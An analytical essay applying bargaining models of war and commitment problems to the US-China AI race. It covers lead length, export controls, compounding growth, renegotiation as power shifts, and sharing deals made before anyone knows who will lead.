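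Now suppose the laggard catches up and the odds are even again in the third year. In the second year the leader is still ahead, but it is now the declining state. Attacking that year is worth 171 to it. If it waits, the laggard can give it that year's 100, but in the third year the laggard can get 45 by fighting, which leaves the leader 55 at most. Peace is therefore worth at most 155 to the leader, so it attacks while it still has the advantage. Powell calls a state in this position "temporarily strong".

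The laggard can foresee this. If it trusted the leader not to attack in the second year, it could wait, because the first year's 100 and at least 45 from the third would exceed the 135 it would get from attacking. But a war in the second year would be worth only 9 to it, so if it expected one, it would do better to attack in the first year, before the lead arrives. A temporary lead can therefore tempt both states to attack.

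A temporary lead isn't necessarily safer than a permanent one. In this example, a permanent lead rules out a deal if war destroys less than about 12 percent of what is left, and a temporary lead does so if war destroys less than about 17 percent. For very patient states with no final year, the limit would be 31 percent in both cases, because the odds move by 45 points whether the lead is arriving or fading.

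A lead of a few months may end before the leader has turned it into usable weapons. But the leader could secure its gains without a war, for example by sabotaging its rival's AI projects to prolong the lead, or by forcing the rival to accept permanent terms.

### How far behind the followers are

US companies have developed every model at the frontier since 2023, according to Epoch AI's capabilities index. In data up to December 2025, Chinese models trailed the frontier by seven months on average, and the gap ranged from four to fourteen months. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, found a similar gap in April 2026. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the leading US models (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, 2026).

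Other figures suggest that the lead has almost gone. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts the gap between the best US and Chinese models at 2.7 percent. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. By October it was around 3 percent, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in the state-owned newspaper China Daily.

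A small difference in scores can coexist with a lag of many months. On easy tests, both models get nearly everything right, so there is little room for a gap. CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 show how much depends on the test:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 97% | 100% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 96% |
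| Fixing software bugs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | 81% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 44% | 78% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 71% |

CAISI also combined its tests into a single scale on which every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher than DeepSeek's model, so its odds are about 12 times as high. On tasks that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed roughly 93 percent of the time.

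The estimated lag also depends on the choice of tests. On the tests DeepSeek itself reported, its model looked only about two months behind. CAISI's estimate is probably the better guide, because CAISI fixed its list of tests in advance and included some that no developer could have trained on. However, CAISI is a US agency and not a neutral judge of a Chinese competitor.

The lag between open-weight and closed models is another measure of how quickly capabilities spread. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone with enough chips can run the model. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026, up from three months in its previous estimate. But this method counts an open model as having caught up once it is no longer clearly worse. Requiring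 a strictly higher score lengthens the lag to six months. The average difference was 8 points on the index, and OpenAI took more than eight months to improve by that much, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

The gap looks wider in cyberattacks, one of the more direct routes from AI to power. When British and American government institutes tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July, it scored 32.2 percent, while the top US models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that by October the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, had matched the level closed models reached six to seven months earlier.

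These estimates suggest that the United States has stayed roughly seven or eight months ahead, with no clear sign that its lead is fading or compounding. How long the resulting advantage lasts depends on whether power comes from reaching a certain level of AI or from being ahead. If a certain level of AI makes a new kind of attack possible, a leader that is always eight months ahead is the only one with that ability for eight months. If power comes from the gap between the two states, the leader keeps its advantage for as long as it stays ahead by that much.

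GLM-5.3 shows how useful a lagging model can be. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief* a controlled test in which it built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, using security fixes that had not yet reached users. A state doesn't need the best model to do this, although the best model may find weaknesses that nobody has fixed.

### How followers keep up

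A follower can skip much of the leader's trial and error, sometimes just by learning that an approach works. When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, it published a graph showing that performance improved as the model spent more computing power on each answer. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) argues that this information alone made similar systems much easier to build.

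A developer can go further through distillation, which means collecting a stronger model's answers and training its own model to imitate them. Any company that sells access to its model runs this risk, because a competitor can pose as a customer. Stealing the weights would be even faster, because the thief would have a finished model at once. But the thief would still need chips to run it, and would have to steal again or do its own research to get the next one.

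A follower that copies the leader tends to stay about the same number of months behind, because it can't copy what the leader has not yet made. To overtake the leader, the follower needs its own discoveries and enough computing power to use them.

China has much less AI computing power than the United States. Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028. Huawei also makes fewer and weaker AI chips than Nvidia. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is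 Huawei?*, estimate that it will therefore produce roughly 25 times less computing power than Nvidia. They think US export controls make Huawei unlikely to catch up by 2030.

Chinese companies have partly made up for this by smuggling chips and renting them abroad. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that trade data suggest smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. Renting may matter more, as ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) estimates China's remote access to foreign data centres at the equivalent of 1 million Nvidia H100 chips this year and 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

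That forecast dates from October. In November, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, the US government and American AI companies moved against smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and distillation all at once. Parekh describes the US lead as growing from between three and six months to nine. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also gives nine months as the upper end. Part of the disagreement about where the race is heading comes from disagreement about where it stood before. A nine-month lead would be a small change from CAISI's eight months, but triple a lead of three.

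### Why a lead might start to compound

The lag since 2023 comes from a period in which people did most AI research and companies sold access to most of their best models. Both conditions may be ending.

If AI takes over AI research, a company can use its best model to build the next one before any competitor has seen the first. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, which suggests this concern is not just theoretical. But a follower can also automate its research with a model that is eight months old, and if new methods still leak, both sides will speed up. Bogaart and colleagues note that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored above the existing trend in November, but they treat its score as a single data point on whether AI is accelerating AI research.

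Automation would also make chips more important. A developer with seven times as much computing power as a follower could run about seven times as many automated researchers, so the follower would still be short of researchers even if it copied every idea. Automation might also make secrets easier to keep, because fewer employees would know them if AI did the research.

Companies already withhold some of their most capable models for safety or commercial reasons, and Epoch AI warns that its estimates may understate the gap as a result. Suppose a Chinese developer is eight months behind the best public US model, and the US company has an internal model that it will not release for another four months. If the Chinese developer has no hidden model of its own, the real lag is twelve months. Outsiders also cannot distil a model that has not been released. But a company that holds back its best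 model gives up revenue, and competitors may release something similar first.

### Could one country outgrow the rest?

An AI lead that made the leading country's economy much larger could last even if research secrets kept leaking. Forethought considers whether that country could come to produce more than 99 percent of world output without attacking anyone.

In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. When all of them grow at the same rate, their relative sizes stay the same. AI that could do both mental and physical work might change this, because a country could spend its output on more AI systems and robots, which would produce more output in turn. Forethought illustrates the feedback with the equation

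Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is a country's starting output and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is kY, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast.

Suppose one country starts with 60 percent of world output and the rest of the world forms a single economy with the other 40 percent. The leader's share rises to 67 percent when its output has doubled, 86 percent when its output has grown tenfold, and 98 percent when its output has grown a hundredfold. The equation makes output infinite at a fixed date, so it can only describe growth before physical limits set in.

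Trade weakens the argument. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if all other countries traded freely with one another, they would together be the larger economy and would outgrow it. To outgrow the rest of the world, a country therefore has to start with more than half of world output. Forethought thinks AI could get the United States there. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought says a similar rise would give the United States about 70 percent. The US share can't itself rise eightfold, because that would be 200 percent of world output, so the comparison works only if the ratio of US output to everyone else's rises eightfold, from 25:75 to 200:75. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

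No country makes everything it needs, though, and making advanced chips depends on suppliers in several countries. Forethought imagines a sudden end to trade that cuts output everywhere to a third of its previous level. An economy that doubled every year would recover in about nineteen months, and its government might accept that temporary loss in exchange for lasting dominance. But if the leader depended on its foreign suppliers more than they depended on it, the end of trade would hurt it more than them.

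Forethought finds the spread of technology the most convincing objection. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American companies would earn the most by selling AI services abroad. An American AI might help a German factory build better robots, which engineers there could then take apart. To prevent this, the US government would have to stop American companies from making very profitable sales. Forethought thinks this would most likely happen through the United States and its allies extending today's chip export controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that seized power might also try to restrict sales.

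If 51 of 100 equal partners outgrew the other 49, they would also set a precedent for 26 of the 51 to do the same to the remaining 25. Partners who expected this might refuse to join the bloc unless a shared ideology or binding promises held it together.

The measured lag of eight months may also be too short for the United States to outproduce the rest of the world. Forethought originally estimated that physical capital, such as factories and robots, would double about once a year after AI matched human abilities. If American output grew that fast while the rest of the world stood still, the American share of world output would rise from 25 to about 35 percent in eight months, and it would take nineteen months to pass 50 percent. Forethought now thinks faster doubling is more plausible after an explosion in AI software.

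It makes a similar calculation for a single company. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of physical capital. A company that started with $1 trillion and had nine months before rivals caught up would have to double its capital every month to exceed that, reaching $512 trillion. If its capital doubled once a year, it would need almost nine years.

A temporary economic lead could still become permanent if the leader used it to claim resources that nobody owns, such as the sun's energy, less than a billionth of which reaches the Earth. A country that produced 90 percent of world output thanks to better technology would lose that advantage once technology reached its limits and others caught up. But if it had taken 90 percent of the solar system's resources by then, it would keep its lead. It is unclear whether a country with 60 percent of output could take more than 60 percent of those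 resources. Either way, a leader that expects to be overtaken would have a reason to claim them early, just as the temporarily strong state had a reason to attack.

Forethought deliberately leaves out the possibility that other countries would use force to stop this. They might have reason to, since being outgrown would leave them facing a permanent lead, even if the leader had broken no rules.

### Agreements under a short lead and a compounding one

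Promises are easier to enforce if the laggard will soon catch up. Unlike Fearon's gunslingers, a leader that expects its rival to catch up in eight months has to fear retaliation, unless it can use those months to make its lead permanent. An agreement could therefore focus on those months, for example by banning the leader from using a new capability against its rival's AI projects or nuclear forces. Patell and Guest similarly argue that if rivals expect an American advantage to be temporary, measures that reassure them by restraining the United States only have to hold until the situation changes.

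A leader with a short lead also gives up less by accepting limits. Suppose being ahead is worth an extra 20 a year. A leader that stops now gives up about 13 if its rival would have caught up in eight months, but about 168 in present value if the lead would have lasted ten years, using the earlier discount factor of 0.96. If the lead compounds, the yearly gain would grow, and so would the laggard's losses if the leader refused to stop.

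The two states may also judge the same limit differently. If an agreement capped AI at the leader's current level, the laggard could keep working until it reached the cap, and an eight-month lead would be gone after about eight months. A leader that expected to lose its lead anyway might accept this, but one that expected to pull further ahead would be giving up a lasting advantage and would probably want something substantial in return.

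Export controls can lengthen the US lead, which gives Washington less reason to exploit it quickly and Beijing more reason to act before it grows. If November's measures add only a month to the lead, the effect on either government should be small. The effect would be much larger if the measures left China without enough chips to run its own AI researchers once research is largely automated.

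## Whether gradual AI progress lets rivals renegotiate step by step

If an AI lead builds up over several years, the two sides can revise their agreement a little each time the balance of power shifts, rather than settle everything at once. Slow shifts can still accumulate and cause a war under Krainin's condition, but in that model the rising state grows stronger whatever its rival does. The best theoretical case for gradual change comes from a model in which a state gains strength only by getting something from its rival.

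### Taking a little at a time

Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, models two states that bargain over something that brings both income and strength, such as territory. Each year the rising state announces a new division, and the declining state either accepts it or goes to war. The winner of a war keeps everything permanently. The odds of winning depend on what each state held the year before, because a state that has just taken a province needs time to turn it to military use.

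Suppose the territory yields 100 a year, each state starts with half of it, and a state's chance of winning a war equals its share. With δ at 0.9, an income of 100 a year forever is worth 1,000 today. If a war would cost the declining state 100, fighting at even odds is worth 400 to it. The rising state can then take one point a year without a fight:

| Year | New division (rising–declining) | Declining state's income this year | Its war value next year, in today's terms | Value of accepting | Value of fighting now |
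|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51–49 | 49 | 351 | 400 | 400 |
| 2 | 52–48 | 48 | 342 | 390 | 390 |
| 3 | 53–47 | 47 | 333 | 380 | 380 |

If the rising state asked for 52 in the first year, accepting would be worth only 390 to its rival, so the rival would fight. A war would hurt the rising state too, so it asks for exactly 51. A year later its rival is slightly weaker, and the rising state can take another point by the same calculation.

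Each slice is c(1 − δ)² of the total, where c is the declining state's cost of war in multiples of one year's stakes. If the territory had no effect on military strength, the rising state could take 10 points in the first year and would then stop. When each loss also weakens the declining state, that state gives up far less at a time, but it keeps giving up territory because no single slice is worth a war. After 40 years the rising state would hold 90 points. Fighting would then be worth nothing to the declining state, which would give up the rest. Fearon calls this "salami tactics", a name he borrows from the economist Thomas Schelling.

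In this model, neither state can make binding commitments, yet they never fight. This result holds as long as the states aren't risk-seeking, they can divide what they are bargaining over as finely as they like, and small changes in holdings cause only small changes in the odds of winning.

For AI, the model fits best where one side needs the other's consent to grow stronger. Two states might negotiate over how many chips one may buy from the other, or over a shared limit on training runs that rises only when both agree. The model fits an open race badly because the leader can continue its research without the laggard's permission. For the model to apply there, a restraint agreement would have to give the laggard a right to refuse further advances, and the leader would have to respect it.

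### When a small concession shifts a lot of power

Some small territorial concessions have large military effects. Fearon mentions the Golan Heights, and ceding a river or a line of fortifications could have a similar effect.

Suppose each state again holds half the territory, but the rising state has the better army and would win a war 70 percent of the time. Fighting would cause each side losses of 100, so war is worth 600 to the rising state and 200 to the declining one. The rising state would rather fight than keep the current division, which gives it only 500. Both would prefer a permanent division of 65 to 35 to war, since it would be worth 650 and 350. However, the next strip of land includes the hills above the declining state's capital, and the rising state would win 95 percent of the time if it held them. If the declining state gave up that strip, it would keep at most 50 this year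 and could not resist any later demand. It therefore fights, because war is worth 200 to it. It would fight even if the strip raised the rising state's chance of winning only from 70 to 74 percent.

A jump does not always lead to war. If half the territory had satisfied the rising state, its rival would have refused to give up the hills and the border would have stayed where it was. In Fearon's model, a jump causes war only if one state is dissatisfied enough to fight. When the two states are equally good at turning resources into military power, this happens only if power is moderately out of balance. A jump that both sides can see coming may also affect when they defect.

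A concession that states cannot divide into small parts has the same effect as a sudden jump in power. Chips are easy to divide, since a rival can buy 10,000 or 10,100 of them, but half of a frontier model's weights are useless and the full set gives the rival the whole model at once.

In Fearon's version, very patient states may go to war over a jump in power of any size. Powell attributes this to the model's assumption that war causes a one-time loss, which becomes trivial next to an endless stream of benefits when states care a great deal about the future. If war instead destroys a share d of everything at stake, the loss remains significant however patient the states are, and the jump must be at least d/(1 − d) to make war certain. At d = 0.2, that threshold is 25 percentage points, the same as for a power shift that arrives on its own.

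The higher limit applies when the state that must concede also makes the offers, and so keeps what the two states save by avoiding war. If the dissatisfied state makes the offers, Powell finds that a jump of any size can lead patient states to war. Even small jumps would therefore be dangerous if an AI leader could dictate terms, while a laggard with bargaining power could tolerate larger ones.

### Whether AI power changes smoothly

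For rivals in AI to renegotiate peacefully as power shifts, four things have to be true:

- Power changes smoothly.
- Both sides can see it change.
- They can revise the terms before the change takes effect.
- The declining state prefers where the process is heading to fighting now.

Broad measures of AI capability support the first condition. Epoch AI's capabilities index has climbed steadily enough for researchers to fit trend lines to it. METR found that Anthropic's pace had doubled, which made the trend steeper without a sudden jump in capability.

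Progress seems less smooth in tests of a single dangerous skill. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network built by the AI Security Institute, a British government body. The institute then built harder networks. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the hardest one in every completed run, without human help. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. According to the abstract of the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the designers had reviewed the network's security and had not deliberately planted a way in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Its quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in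 computing.

The conditions were easier than they would be in a real attack. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Even so, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre titled its response *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

Steady progress can produce a sudden jump in results on a test that a model either passes or fails. Suppose an attack has 40 steps, all of which must work. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time will complete the attack about once in 70 attempts. At 99 percent, it will succeed about two times in three.

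But the underlying progress has also been faster than forecast. The AI Security Institute estimates models' time horizon on hacking tasks, much as METR does for other tasks. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the institute's estimate of the doubling time fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026, which raises the implied growth from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold a year. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend. It was unclear whether this was a new trend or a one-time jump, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. The institute has called the two models' results "recent jumps".

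A deal depends on whether power shifts suddenly, which varies with the target. A state that gets nine-tenths of the way into its rival's missile command network has gained very little, but the last tenth might change the balance overnight. Most of a country's networks matter much less individually, and their defences vary widely. An attacker whose skill grows steadily would get into more of them each month, so its power over the country would also grow steadily.

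AI also helps defenders. In early November, the head of the National Cyber Security Centre said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of weaknesses in a single update, and that Linux kernel developers had patched more than a thousand in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Later that month, the agency reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). A leader gains power over its rival only to the extent that its attacks improve faster than the rival's defences, and the gain may fade once the rival has a similar model.

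Under Powell's higher limit, a jump of a few points from this source would rule out a deal only if a conflict could settle the contest with very little destruction.

### Whether both sides can see the change

Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the speed of progress surprised even the AI Security Institute, which designed the test. A foreign government that sees only released models and published scores would have even less warning.

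In a RAND collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that slow progress is dangerous because rivals are unsure of each other's capabilities and intentions. They can count missiles, but much of what makes an AI system powerful is hidden in private code, data and computing clusters. Under this uncertainty, rivals tend to assume the worst and may strike before they fall behind. The longer this period lasts, the more chances they have to miscalculate. Kreps therefore thinks a faster path to AGI could be safer, provided that governments can follow the progress. AGI could then help them predict how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade, so that they misread each other less often.

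Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in the same collection that speed itself causes crises. Companies that fear falling behind cut corners on safety and security. They sometimes held a finished model for many months before release, but the outside testing they now describe typically lasts only days or weeks. A government might also feel forced to strike first if it believed a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons, and Brundage thinks the strategic balance could change within weeks or months. Automated military systems might escalate a clash before any leader understood what was happening.

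Kreps and Brundage both draw on the Cold War. Kreps points to the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962, when the superpowers were deeply unsure of each other. Brundage looks at the calmer period that followed and stresses that it took years of diplomacy and contacts between the two militaries to reach. The superpowers set up a hotline only after the Cuban crisis had shown how badly they needed one.

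A simple calculation illustrates their disagreement. If each year of ambiguity carried a 3 percent risk of war, the risk over twenty years would be 46 percent. A race that ended the ambiguity in two years would be safer unless it raised the yearly risk above 26 percent, almost nine times as high. Neither author estimates these risks. The calculation also assumes that the danger ends when AGI arrives, but it might only begin then if AGI gave one state a large advantage.

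Kreps's argument depends more on openness than on speed. Kreps assumes that governments and competing companies can observe test results, the scale of training and other signs of progress. A slow path with the same openness would be just as easy to follow and would leave more time to respond. Speed helps only if a slow path would be more secretive, but competition seems more likely to make the fast path more secretive. Anthropic's redactions from METR's assessment and companies' unreleased models are signs of this secrecy. Kreps also concedes that a state that opens up while its rival stays secretive may be at a disadvantage. The collection's editors suggest that the dispute may depend on whether competitive pressure makes openness less likely.

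Kreps expects full AGI to take another 15 to 30 years, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Progress in 2026 has been closer to Brundage's timetable. A short and ambiguous race now seems more likely than the long wait Kreps fears, and it would combine both authors' worries.

Brundage's case also has a gap, because fierce competition explains the corner-cutting at least as well as speed does, and a slow race can be fierce too. Some of the crises Brundage lists, such as a terrorist attack with an AI-designed pathogen, don't require any shift in power between states. Of Brundage's points, the fear of a rival's imminent breakthrough bears most directly on renegotiation, because a state that expects the balance of power to change in weeks may not wait for the next round of talks.

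### Whether talks can keep up

In Fearon's model, if the rising state seizes too much, the declining state can always attack before the new territory makes the rising state stronger. The length of a round therefore depends on how long it takes to turn a gain into military power and how long it takes to answer an offer.

The time rivals have to respond to an AI advance varies widely. Building a data centre takes many months, and rivals may spot the construction from space. A better algorithm can run on existing chips as soon as researchers have tested it. If the leader could use a secret advance within weeks, the laggard might learn of it too late to respond.

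Diplomacy moved more slowly than AI in 2026. The United States and China agreed in September on a channel for AI incidents, but by mid-November they had not announced who would staff it. In April, the hardest of the AI Security Institute's networks that a model had broken into was small and weakly defended. By December, a model had broken into a harder one, Zero Energy. Martin quotes a June warning from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, about AI's effect on cyberattacks and defence: "The timeline is not years, it is months."

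Bargaining more often would help only a little. If the two states in the territorial example bargained every month instead of every year, each slice would shrink to less than a tenth of a point, and the rising state would gain about 1.1 points a year instead of 1. The pace the declining state will tolerate depends mainly on how much a war would cost it and how patient it is. An AI leader that wanted to gain 30 points in a year would have to offer something else in return, such as money or access to its models.

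Governments could save time by agreeing on a formula beforehand instead of negotiating after every advance. For example, the laggard might receive wider access to the leader's models whenever the leader passed a certain test. But this would bring back the original commitment problem, because the leader would owe the laggard the most when it was strongest, and nobody could force it to comply.

### Where the concessions end

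In the first territorial example, each point of territory adds a point to the rising state's chance of winning, and the declining state eventually loses everything. It accepts this because the worst losses are far off and a war might destroy it sooner.

The declining state loses less if territory matters less in war. If each extra point of territory added only half a point to the chance of winning, the slices would shrink and the division would approach 70 to 30. The declining state would then still win a war 40 percent of the time. Fighting would be worth 300 to it, the same as an income of 30 a year forever, so the rising state could take no more.

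If each extra point of holdings added two points to a state's odds, each concession would lead to more concessions. Starting from an even division, the state making the demands would have everything in a little over twenty years. But if it started with 35 points, it would have to keep making concessions itself and would end up with 10. Fearon finds the same pattern under many other bargaining procedures. When holdings strongly affect the odds, an initial imbalance tends to grow until the weaker state has almost nothing.

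As AI advances, a weakening state's concessions could level off or keep growing. A state with a secure nuclear arsenal can lose ground in many other areas and still deter an invasion, so its concessions should stop well before it loses its independence. Computing power may be more dangerous to concede. If AI does most AI research, a state that gains chips can use them to develop better AI, which would strengthen its bargaining position when it asks for more chips. A state that is falling behind and foresees this might still prefer a slow decline to a war now, but each concession would make the next one harder to refuse.

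Even when step-by-step renegotiation keeps the peace, it may do so because the weaker side keeps making concessions. No agreement in the territorial example lasts longer than a year. Such frequent revision is a greater problem for a restraint agreement than for a border, because a restraint agreement is meant to hold AI below a certain level. Suppose the leader used its growing strength to get the limit on training runs doubled at every yearly review. After ten years, the limit would be about a thousand times higher. Neither state would have cheated, withdrawn or attacked, but the agreement would no longer restrain anyone, and both would face the dangers that had led them to sign it.

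The laggard could refuse any increase in the agreed limit. The agreement would then hold as long as the leader preferred it to an open race. Once the leader expected to gain more by leaving, the refusal would give it a reason to withdraw.

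## Uncertainty about who will gain the lead

In the examples so far, both states know which of them is rising. If neither knows, each has as much to gain as to lose from the coming power shift, which might make it easier to agree on limits.

### Sharing before anyone has won

Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* (2014) that as long as nobody can tell which project will build superintelligence first, every project has a reason to join a collaboration that shares the benefits. Once a project pulls ahead, it has less to gain from sharing. Bostrom therefore sees a reason to start collaborating early, behind a "veil of ignorance". The phrase comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who imagined people choosing the rules of a society without knowing their own place in it.

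Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, compare such a deal to insurance. The deal appeals to anyone who prefers a sure thing to a gamble. They argue that most people would rather be certain of controlling their own life than have a one in ten chance of controlling ten lives and a nine in ten chance of controlling none.

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) works through a deal of this kind between the United States and China. Without a deal, one country gains a decisive strategic advantage and controls 10,000 units of resources, while the other keeps 1. Both value every tenfold increase equally, so going from 1 unit to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 10,000. If each is equally likely to win, both would accept a guaranteed 100 units instead of the gamble, and an equal split would give them 5,000 each.

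| US chance of winning | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Share of all resources left over as gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 98% |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 60% |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 37% |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 9% |

Both sides prefer an equal split to the gamble as long as the US chance is between about 8 and 92 percent. The gain from a deal tends to shrink with time because news reduces it on average, though some news may bring the odds closer to even. Starting from even odds, for example, news that moved the US chance to either 90 or 10 percent would cut the gain from 98 to 60 percent.

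These large gains from sharing depend on the states valuing additional resources much less once they already have a lot. If they valued every unit equally, the gamble would be worth about 5,000 to each of them at even odds, and sharing would benefit them only by avoiding a conflict. Bostrom also acknowledges that many people care about rank. Two states cannot both be first, however much there is to divide, so a government that wants primacy may see little value in a guaranteed half.

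It is also less uncertain who will gain the lead than it was in 2014. The United States now leads by seven or eight months and has most of the world's AI computing power. In Forethought's model, the United States would settle for 16 percent of the total even if it gave itself an 80 percent chance of winning, but it would be in a strong position to demand more.

### What the winner does afterwards

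One objection is that the winner can refuse to share. Forethought accepts that a state confident of taking most of the resources would have a strong reason to defect.

An example with invented numbers shows how far not knowing who will lead can reduce the incentive to defect. The calculations apply Powell's condition to a case that Powell does not discuss. Suppose two very patient states are evenly matched, and a conflict would destroy a fifth of everything at stake. Next year, a coin toss will decide which state develops advanced AI first. That state's chance of winning a conflict will then rise from 50 to 90 percent.

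Before the toss, each state expects to get 40 percent of the total from a conflict, so both prefer any fixed split between 40–60 and 60–40. After it, the winner can take 72 percent by force and the loser only 8, so both prefer a split to conflict only if it gives the winner between 72 and 92 percent. The winner will therefore break any split that was acceptable before the toss, since those give it at most 60 percent.

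The bargaining range is as wide before the toss as after it, because these states care only about average outcomes. Not knowing who will win only moves the range to the middle. For states that dislike risk, as in Forethought's model, this uncertainty also widens the range. In both cases, it gives the loser no way to enforce the deal.

Both sides would keep to an equal split after the toss, even without an enforcer, if a conflict destroyed at least 44 percent of what was at stake, because the winner of the toss could then get no more than half by fighting. If Fearon is right that nuclear arsenals will remain secure, a conflict between nuclear powers might destroy that much.

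### Learning the result too early

Not knowing who will gain the lead removes the motive for preventive action. Before the toss, each state's expected chance of prevailing next year is still 50 percent, so the expected shift is zero. Even if a state received only its war value after the toss, it would average 40 percent of the total (half of 72 plus half of 8), as much as it would get by attacking now.

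Now suppose a signal reveals the winner a few months before its new power arrives. The future loser is still evenly matched and can get 40 percent by attacking. If it waits, the winner can credibly promise it no more than 28 percent. The expected shift is 40 percentage points, well above the threshold of 25, so the loser attacks. If the signal came only when the power arrived, the loser would be too weak to do anything but accept the winner's terms. The danger therefore lies in the months between the signal and the arrival of the power.

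Bostrom describes a similar moment, when one of two nations racing to build superintelligence visibly pulls ahead. The other may launch a desperate strike, and the front-runner may strike first because it expects an attack.

A signal can cause an attack without being certain. In the example, it rules out a deal if it is right more than about 81 percent of the time. If the two states would split the surplus from avoiding conflict evenly after the toss, 66 percent is enough. METR's finding that AI has accelerated research at Anthropic is a signal of this general kind, since it became public before any military effect. But it doesn't show how fast Chinese companies are moving, so it is weak evidence about who will gain the lead.

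Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, analyses random shifts more generally. Both sides know the odds of each change but not which change will come. The condition for a deal to fail is the same as before, except that the rising state's later war value becomes an average over everything that might happen:

δE[R₂] − R₁ > B − (R₁ + D₁).

Before the toss, the left side is about zero for patient states. But Powell shows that some chance of conflict is already unavoidable if every peaceful path passes through a point where the condition holds. An early signal creates such a point whichever way the coin lands. An expected shift of zero today therefore does not guarantee peace if both sides know that a clear signal is coming.

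### Taking turns in the lead

Cooperation is harder to sustain when a single toss decides who gains power, because the loser never gets another chance. Powell discusses a model by the political scientist Rui de Figueiredo in which two parties alternate in government at random and each can repeal the other's policies. Suppose having both parties' policies in force is worth 0.7 to each party, compared with 1 for having only its own and 0 for having only its opponent's. If both parties always repeal each other's policies, the average value each gets equals its share of time in office. Both therefore do better by leaving each other's policies alone if each expects to govern less than 70 percent of the time.

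Patient parties can keep this up without an enforcer, because whoever governs today will be in opposition again. If one party almost always governs, the other cannot punish it often enough. When the weak party does get a rare turn in office, it will instead lock in its policies, for example by creating an agency that is hard to abolish, even though this makes them work less well. De Figueiredo found some evidence of this in US state legislatures, where fiscal conservatives were more likely to propose a line-item veto when their hold on power was weak.

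AI developers might take turns in the same way if new methods kept appearing in unexpected places. But a state that loses a war may not survive to compete again, as a government that loses an election does. Suppose the coin in the earlier example is tossed again every year. This year's winner can get 72 percent by fighting now. If it waits, its rival can get an average of 40 percent by fighting next year, which leaves the winner with at most 60 percent, so it attacks while it is ahead. Uncertainty about the next leader supports cooperation only if the current leader cannot make its gains permanent.

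### Binding the winner in advance

Forethought considers ways to bind both sides before they know who will win. They could grow in step, so that neither gets far enough ahead to defect safely. They could give AI systems the authority to retaliate against a breach, or to damage their own side's assets if its government broke the deal. They could also build a joint AI-controlled military force strong enough to enforce the terms. In the coin-toss example, any such arrangement would have to leave a defecting winner worse off by at least 22 percent of the total, the difference between the 72 percent it could take and the 50 percent it promised to accept.

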